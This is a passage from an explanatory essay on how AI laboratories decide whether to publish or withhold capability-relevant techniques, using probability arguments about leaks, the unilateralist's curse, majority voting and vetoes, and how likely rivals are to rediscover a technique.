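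Private sharing becomes unreliable as the group grows. If 30 people each independently have a 95% chance of keeping a secret, the chance that all of them do is 0.95³⁰ ≈ 21%. A technique shared with a rival company's safety team can also leak within that company, because the team works alongside the people who could use the saving.

Wasil and colleagues suggest ways to make these decisions less dependent on the researchers who want to publish. A review board with members from safety and security teams would judge each release, using a questionnaire about catastrophic risks. Researchers could store withheld findings in a private, time-stamped repository to prove later that they had the result first. That would weaken one of the strongest motives for publishing quickly.

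Whatever the laboratory chooses, it should first write down when it expects rivals to find the saving and how many safety teams it expects to use the method. It can later compare these estimates with what happened. After a few dozen decisions, it would know whether it tends to overestimate or underestimate how long rediscovery takes. No AI company is known to have published such a comparison.

### One willing publisher

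A laboratory can keep a technique secret, but it can't stop another group that finds the technique from publishing it, as DeepSeek did with its reasoning method after OpenAI released o1. Sometimes one person makes that decision. In 2019 Connor Leahy, then a student, announced that he had built a full-sized replica of GPT-2 and planned to release it. He decided against it after talking to OpenAI staff and others, but two graduates released their own replica that August.

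The problem gets worse when groups judge the risks separately. Suppose five laboratories have the same technique and publishing it would be harmful. Each recognises this with a probability of 90%, and each publishes if it gets the answer wrong. The probability that at least one of them publishes is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

If each of ten laboratories independently has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish, the chance that at least one does so is 65%. Bostrom and two colleagues named this problem the unilateralist's curse. The group most optimistic about publishing decides for everyone, and it is likely to have underestimated the harm. Wasil and colleagues add that publication can't be undone, whereas a laboratory that keeps a secret can still release it later.

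If the five laboratories voted and followed the majority, they would publish the technique only if at least three of them were wrong, which has a probability of about 0.9%. This is why Cotra asked other people before funding the benchmarks, and why Conjecture consults outsiders. In practice the improvement would be smaller, because people who have read the same arguments tend to make the same mistakes. Christiano thought small groups shouldn't act against a consensus about risk. He believed most safety researchers supported sharing information about capabilities, and said he would become more sceptical if a majority in some relevant community turned out to oppose it.

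A veto creates the opposite problem. If publishing would be beneficial but any of five reviewers can block it, and each is independently wrong 10% of the time, they will wrongly withhold the result 41% of the time. Conjecture's requirement that every project member agree has this bias towards secrecy. The bias is reasonable for a technique that could do great harm, but it also holds back useful safety research.

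Withholding a technique delays its disclosure less when more groups already have it. If each of four other laboratories has a 10% chance of publishing in any given month, one of them will do so after about three months on average. Staying silent then delays disclosure by only those three months, and publishing first does correspondingly little harm. Staying silent delays disclosure most when no other group has the technique or is close to finding it.
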